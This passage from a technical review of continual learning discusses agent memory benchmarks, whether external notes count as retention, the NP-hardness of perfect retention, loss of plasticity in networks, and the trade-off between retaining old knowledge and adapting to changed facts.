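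These scores show that long sequences of professional work are still difficult for agents, but they provide little evidence about retention. The team did not run the same agents with their notes erased between ladders, a comparison it acknowledges would be needed to measure what the notes contribute. An agent might fail the fourth assignment because it forgot something from the first, or because the fourth is hard. The second run doesn't settle this either, since it adds both feedback and another attempt.

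The steep fall along the ladder is also weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. In its first run, Opus 5 passed the first level of 79 per cent of the ladders but all five levels of only 20 per cent. Among the ladders where it had passed the previous level, it passed the second level in 62 per cent, the third in 76 per cent, the fourth in 67 per cent and the fifth in 80 per cent. These rates don't decline, even though the checklists get longer. The remaining ladders are probably the ones that suit the agent, which would help keep the rates up. An agent that never forgot anything could produce the same fall with pass rates like these.

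Six models each ran in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the second run, they passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in one harness and 16.8 per cent in the other. Better memory could explain some of this difference, but so could better handling of files and tools.

Current agents score well below the maximum on all three benchmarks. Only Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL compare an agent that has memory with one that lacks it, so only they provide an estimate of how much experience helps. The results of Continual Learning Exam are consistent with those estimates but do not confirm them.

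### A score of zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) reaches a quite different result. It divides human-level general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 for it. Both models are now old, but the reason for the score still applies to any system with fixed weights.

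Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long input as a substitute for long-term memory rather than a form of it, and they say that retrieval from documents can hide a lack of such memory. By their standard, an agent could show a large gain on Continual Learning Bench and still score zero for long-term memory. Which result is the better guide to human-like retention depends on whether notes and retrieval count as memory.

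### Whether notes and retrieval count as retention

The simplest argument for counting stored notes as continual learning is that they work. A user who mentioned a nut allergy last month cares whether the assistant avoids nuts, not which component stored the fact. People also rely on written records, such as diaries and calendars. Pacchiardi and colleagues and Continual Learning Exam both define continual learning broadly enough to include stored notes.

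A store of notes beside a slow-changing network resembles the fast and slow systems that McClelland's theory attributes to the brain. A person can also read the notes and correct one outdated fact without changing anything else, whereas language models that learned revised facts through training tended to lose some unchanged facts as well.

The main objection to counting an agent's notes as learning is that the model itself has learned nothing. Erasing the notes returns the agent to its starting state, which is how Continual Learning Bench obtains its baseline. GDumb made a similar point about replay buffers. The amnesic patient HM kept his older memories after losing his fast memory store, but an agent that loses its notes keeps no memory of its earlier use.

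Notes also seem to suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. One line can record that electronics prices are in cents, but not a feel for when an opponent is bluffing or the finger movements of a violinist. The gains in the table of six tasks loosely fit this idea, since they were largest where the agent could keep data and facts and smallest in poker and the disease studies. However, the poker opponents followed fixed rules that would have fitted in a few sentences, so the agents failed there at least partly because they did not work out the rules.

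A third objection is that external memory brings back the forgetting it was meant to avoid. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that old and new experiences compete when an agent has room for only a few of them in its input. The old note still exists, but a newer and less useful one takes its place in the input, so to the user the agent has forgotten it.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found this kind of interference in agents that repair code. Instructions learned from one family of tasks could harm work on another. Restricting each task to lessons from its own family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with no change to the stored lessons. In 27 further sequences, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did slightly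 worse than no updating. Separating memories is the same remedy as parameter isolation and has the same weakness, since the agent has to know which family a task belongs to.

These failures are at least easier to locate than forgetting inside a network. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) compares an agent using its own memory with a model given the complete history and another given exactly the right passages. If a model answers correctly with the right passages but not with its own memory, the memory system did not store or retrieve them. If it fails even with the right passages, the problem is its reasoning.

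Notes should probably count as retention by the whole system but not by the network, and researchers who compare agents with people should state which of the two they are measuring. Ebbinghaus could not look at his lists before reciting them. An agent with fixed weights that took his test in a new session, without its notes, would necessarily show zero savings. If the agent may use its notes, the person should have a notebook too, and would then forget far less than the classic curves suggest.

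Even with equal notebooks, a person who answers 40 questions about the same database would soon stop needing to look up the price format, while an agent with fixed weights would have to read it again every time. Training methods such as self-distillation can move information from a model's input into its weights, but Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights, and neither did the other agent benchmarks described here.

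## Why retention has a cost: theory and long task sequences

Unlike an agent with fixed weights, a network that keeps learning can retain old knowledge only by using more memory or computation, or by giving up some of its ability to learn new tasks. Some of these limits would affect any learner, including a brain, and some come from the way people train networks.

### Perfect retention is NP-hard in general

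Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, worked out what an algorithm would need in order never to forget. They give every task a pass mark, such as an average error below some threshold. Let $S_t$ be the set of all weight settings that pass task $t$. A learner is optimal if its weights always pass the current task and every earlier one, whatever sequence of tasks arrives. After task $t$ they must therefore lie in the intersection

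$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

In the earlier two-weight network, every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ solves task A and every point with $w_1 = 0$ solves task B, so the two solution sets intersect only at (0, 2).

Finding a point in an intersection is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap. For some families of sets, deciding whether they overlap is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard whenever the tasks can produce every set in such a family.

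Their main example is a linear model that has to predict each training value to within a fixed error. Each training example sets an upper and a lower limit on a linear combination of the model's weights, so the acceptable weights form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. This is weaker support for the conclusion than it seems, because a learner that stored all the limits could find weights that satisfy them in polynomial time by linear programming. The conclusion is more convincing for neural networks, whose sets of good weights have much more complicated shapes.

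The second result concerns memory. After task A, the two-weight network has weights (1, 1). If the next task required an output of 5 for the input (1, 0), only (5, −3) would solve both tasks, and a different target would require a different point on task A's line. The learner has no information about which task is coming, so it has to keep enough information to recover the whole line, which Knoblauch and colleagues call perfect memory. The main assumption is that later tasks could single out any of the remaining solutions.

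Perfect memory can hold less than a complete record of the past. Here, task A's single example is enough to recover the line, but EWC can't recover it because it saves only the point (1, 1) and a separate stiffness for each weight. Knoblauch and colleagues think this explains why replay usually works better than regularisation, since stored examples describe the old solutions more accurately than a penalty around one of them does.

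### Why good approximate learners remain possible

The hardness result is a worst-case result for learners that must handle every sequence from a very broad family of tasks. Real tasks often share structure that makes the search easier. The result also counts missing the pass mark as forgetting, even when the learner misses it only slightly. Finding the best weights for a single task can be NP-hard too, even in tiny networks, yet gradient descent usually finds good ones.

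Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a solution close to the best one. Knoblauch and colleagues suggest that continual learning might have such algorithms too, but nobody had tried to find them when they wrote. They describe existing methods as heuristics without guarantees. Progressive networks do guarantee retention, but they need more memory with every task.

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) take the hardness result as a reason to study learners with limited resources. They define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions. Roughly, if a learner updates on data that it already expects, its predictions should stay the same on average. Suppose it gives a coin an even chance of landing heads. Under a standard Bayesian rule, its estimate rises to 2/3 after one head and falls to 1/3 after one tail. The learner expects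 each result half the time, so the average is still 1/2.

Sanati and colleagues proved that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense. It lets a learner adapt without losing information, but a network would need a probability for every possible setting of its weights. EWC's bell curve is a crude approximation of those probabilities. They also tested deep learning on classification, regression, data generation and reinforcement learning, and found forgetting in all of them. Models that forgot less did not always train more efficiently.

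### Data per task, similarity and order

In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) study a more limited learner, which sees each example once and replays nothing. They assume convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. They define forgetting as the increase in squared distance between the current weights and an old task's best weights.

Their results are upper bounds, so they limit how bad forgetting can get but don't show that any forgetting must occur. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the bound depends on

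$$q = 4(1 - \gamma\mu)^n$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $\mu$ the smallest curvature and $n$ the number of examples per task. With $\gamma\mu = 0.01$, $q$ is 1.46 for 100 examples and 0.20 for 300. More data lowers $q$, which reduces the part of the bound that comes from differences between tasks. But the part that comes from noise in the updates grows with $n$ and eventually dominates.

A larger distance between two tasks' best weights never lowers the bound. The best task order depends on $q$. When $q$ is below 1, the bound is lower if similar tasks are far apart in the sequence, and when $q$ is above 1, it is lower if they are close together.

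Cao and colleagues then trained small networks on six tasks, with five runs per condition. Real networks don't have convex losses, so these experiments only test whether the same trends appear. The table shows accuracy in percent and backward transfer in percentage points.

| Examples per task | Permuted MNIST, accuracy | Permuted MNIST, backward transfer | Split CIFAR-100, accuracy | Split CIFAR-100, backward transfer |
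|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 72.5 | +3.0 | 44.4 | −18.0 |
| 2,500 | 68.7 | −7.3 | 42.5 | −24.8 |
| 5,000 | 57.9 | −15.6 | 39.5 | −25.3 |

More data per task made the final network worse. The published scores imply that average accuracy just after training on a task was only about one point higher with 5,000 examples than with 1,500 on both image sets, which is too small a difference to explain the extra forgetting. The extra updates seem to have moved the weights further from the solutions to old tasks without much improving the solutions to new ones.

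Less similar tasks also caused more forgetting. On Permuted MNIST, average accuracy was 75.1 per cent when a later task used the same pixel order as the first task, and 70.2 per cent when it used a completely different one. Task order mattered less. Moving two nearly identical tasks from neighbouring positions to opposite ends of the sequence lowered accuracy by about two points on both image sets.

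The similarity result does not hold in every case. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity, a pattern their bounds cannot capture. In the planet experiment, too, a rule that differed by 30 degrees interfered more than one that differed by 180.

### Thousands of tasks and the loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this separately from forgetting. They took 1,000 classes from ImageNet and made each task a choice between two of them, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 600 small images of each class for 250 passes and was then tested on 100 others. It then moved to another pair, for up to 5,000 tasks.

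Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. The test covered only the newest pair, so forgetting old pairs could not lower the score directly. Networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the ordinary way did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes they did worse.

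In a second experiment, the network received the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time but kept training on all the old images. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Full replay therefore doesn't prevent this problem. Cho and colleagues similarly found that large replay buffers made new classes harder to learn.

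The third experiment used a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even when the floor's friction never changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

In these networks, many units had become almost inactive or nearly duplicated one another, and the weights in the ant's network had grown steadily. A new network starts with small, varied random weights, which give gradient descent many different features to develop, but these networks lost that variety over long training.

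### Continual backpropagation resets little-used units

Dohare and colleagues restore the variety with continual backpropagation, which adds a small step to ordinary training. The program keeps a usefulness score $u_i$ for every hidden unit and updates it at each step:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's current output and $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its output were 0.01, it would contribute 0.006.

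Occasionally, the program picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't change the network's answers at first. The unit can't be reset again for a set number of steps, which gives it time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the program replaced about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 steps.

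This method kept the network able to learn throughout the 5,000 image tasks and removed the shortfall on CIFAR-100. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well on the image pairs, so resetting units isn't the only remedy. Several popular techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Larger language models lose plasticity later

Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources for a systematic study of large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested smaller ones, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the layer that represents tokens. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how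 quickly its error fell.

At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. In every model, the trend eventually reversed. If $P$ is the number of weights, the fitted number of language blocks before the reversal is

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

Doubling the model's size therefore delays the reversal by about 77 per cent. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a reversal after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation from models less than a third of that size, and the measured effects were often small. The 314-million-weight model's score on Vietnamese improved by more than 1.5 per cent before it began to worsen.

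Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of task can't be the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find a single explanation. Inactive units became more common in two of the three models they examined closely. The third, a 12-million-weight model, lost the most plasticity, but its inactive units did not become more common during most of its decline.

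### Sutton's view that forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, worked on continual backpropagation with Dohare. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

The 2024 experiments don't establish this, because none of them measured whether a network could still perform old tasks without further training on them. The usefulness score might even reduce retention. It gives little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps ago, so a unit needed only for an old task can get a low score and be reset.

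The broader idea of scoring weights by their usefulness is more promising. A method by Elsayed and Mahmood uses such scores to protect useful weights while adding random variation to others. A score that also accounted for old tasks could help with both problems, but it would need some record of what those tasks require.

Sutton and Javed argue for a "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any learner that the learner's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating. If they are right, retaining everything it learns may be the wrong goal for a learner.

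### When an old fact has changed

Suppose a product costs 10 euros one year and 14 euros the next. A very simple learner stores one number as its answer to "What does it cost?" Joint training on equal amounts of data from both years gives 12, the number that minimises the average squared error.

| Learner's answer | Squared error, old price | Squared error, current price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
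| 10 (perfect retention) | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 (joint training) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 (full adaptation) | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The answer 12 scores best on a standard average over both tasks, even though it was never the price. For a customer today, 14 is the best of the three answers, and the one given by perfect retention is the worst.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, make this argument for continual learning in general. They judge a learner by its average error, over its whole lifetime, on whatever it faces at the time. By this measure, they argue, joint training is the right target only if the future resembles the past.

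They compare joint training, which replays all past tasks, with a learner that starts afresh on each task. Starting afresh costs extra error until the learner catches up, while joint training can cause a permanent error because its answer is a compromise. If tasks last longer than a critical duration, the fresh start wins:

$$N = \frac{\text{total start-up error of fresh learner} - \text{total start-up error of joint learner}}{\text{permanent extra error of joint learner per step}}$$

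In the price example, the permanent extra error is 4. If the start-up errors total 80 and 20, the critical duration is (80 − 20)/4 = 15 steps. There is no critical duration when joint training causes no permanent error.

The table shows average performance during training, in per cent. The image scores are accuracies, and the robot score is the success rate.

| Test | Fresh start | Joint training | Difference |
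|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image classes as they changed from 2004 to 2014 | 46.5 | 68.1 | +21.6 |
| Five unrelated image collections | 47.0 | 43.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten simulated robot-arm tasks | 51.4 | 27.4 | −24.0 |

Old data helped when the images changed gradually and hurt when the tasks had little in common. Part of the harm comes from the limit on computation. Both learners made the same number of updates, so by the tenth task only a tenth of the joint learner's training examples came from the current task. The measure also does not count the ability to return to an old task, which standard benchmarks test.

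A compromise is to replay only a window of recent tasks. Lanzillota and colleagues show that, in their simplified model, the best window depends on how the tasks change. If the best solutions stay within a fixed region, the learner should replay all past tasks. If they move steadily in one direction, it should use only the current task. If they change randomly, a limited window is best. In one simulation, the best window fell from 173 tasks to one as task length rose from one step to 1,000.

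Lanzillota and colleagues allow that retention can be best, and they accept joint training as the standard where memory matters for reasons other than current performance. Their argument is stronger against keeping old answers than against keeping old information. A learner that stored the date with each price could answer correctly for both years. People often do this, for instance when they remember that an address is a friend's previous one. Lanzillota and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner with unlimited resources could keep everything and still adapt.

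### Which limits apply to brains

The hardness result doesn't depend on how a learner works, so it would apply to a brain that had to keep passing every old task no matter which tasks came next. Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve shows that people don't meet that standard, and the tasks they face usually have more in common than those in the theorem. Limited storage also affects brains. In Cook's study, the number of items pigeons remembered eventually stopped growing.

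Changed facts are a problem for any learner that must give one answer and can't tell which period a question is about. In the planet experiment, for instance, some people overwrote the old rule.

The bounds for learning in one pass are much more specific to networks because they assume gradient descent without replay, whereas brains replay some of their experience. Overwriting may also depend on how a system uses its units. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) describes a modelling study in which inhibition acts on particular dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. This allows overlapping groups of neurons to form without erasing existing memories. The model shows only that brains could avoid overwriting this way.

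Loss of plasticity in networks also seems to come largely from the training method, since small changes to it prevented the loss in Dohare's experiments. Cook's pigeons showed no such loss over three years. But people find some things harder to learn later in life, such as the Korean sounds that the Dutch adults struggled to tell apart. It is unknown whether this difficulty has anything in common with inactive units in a network.
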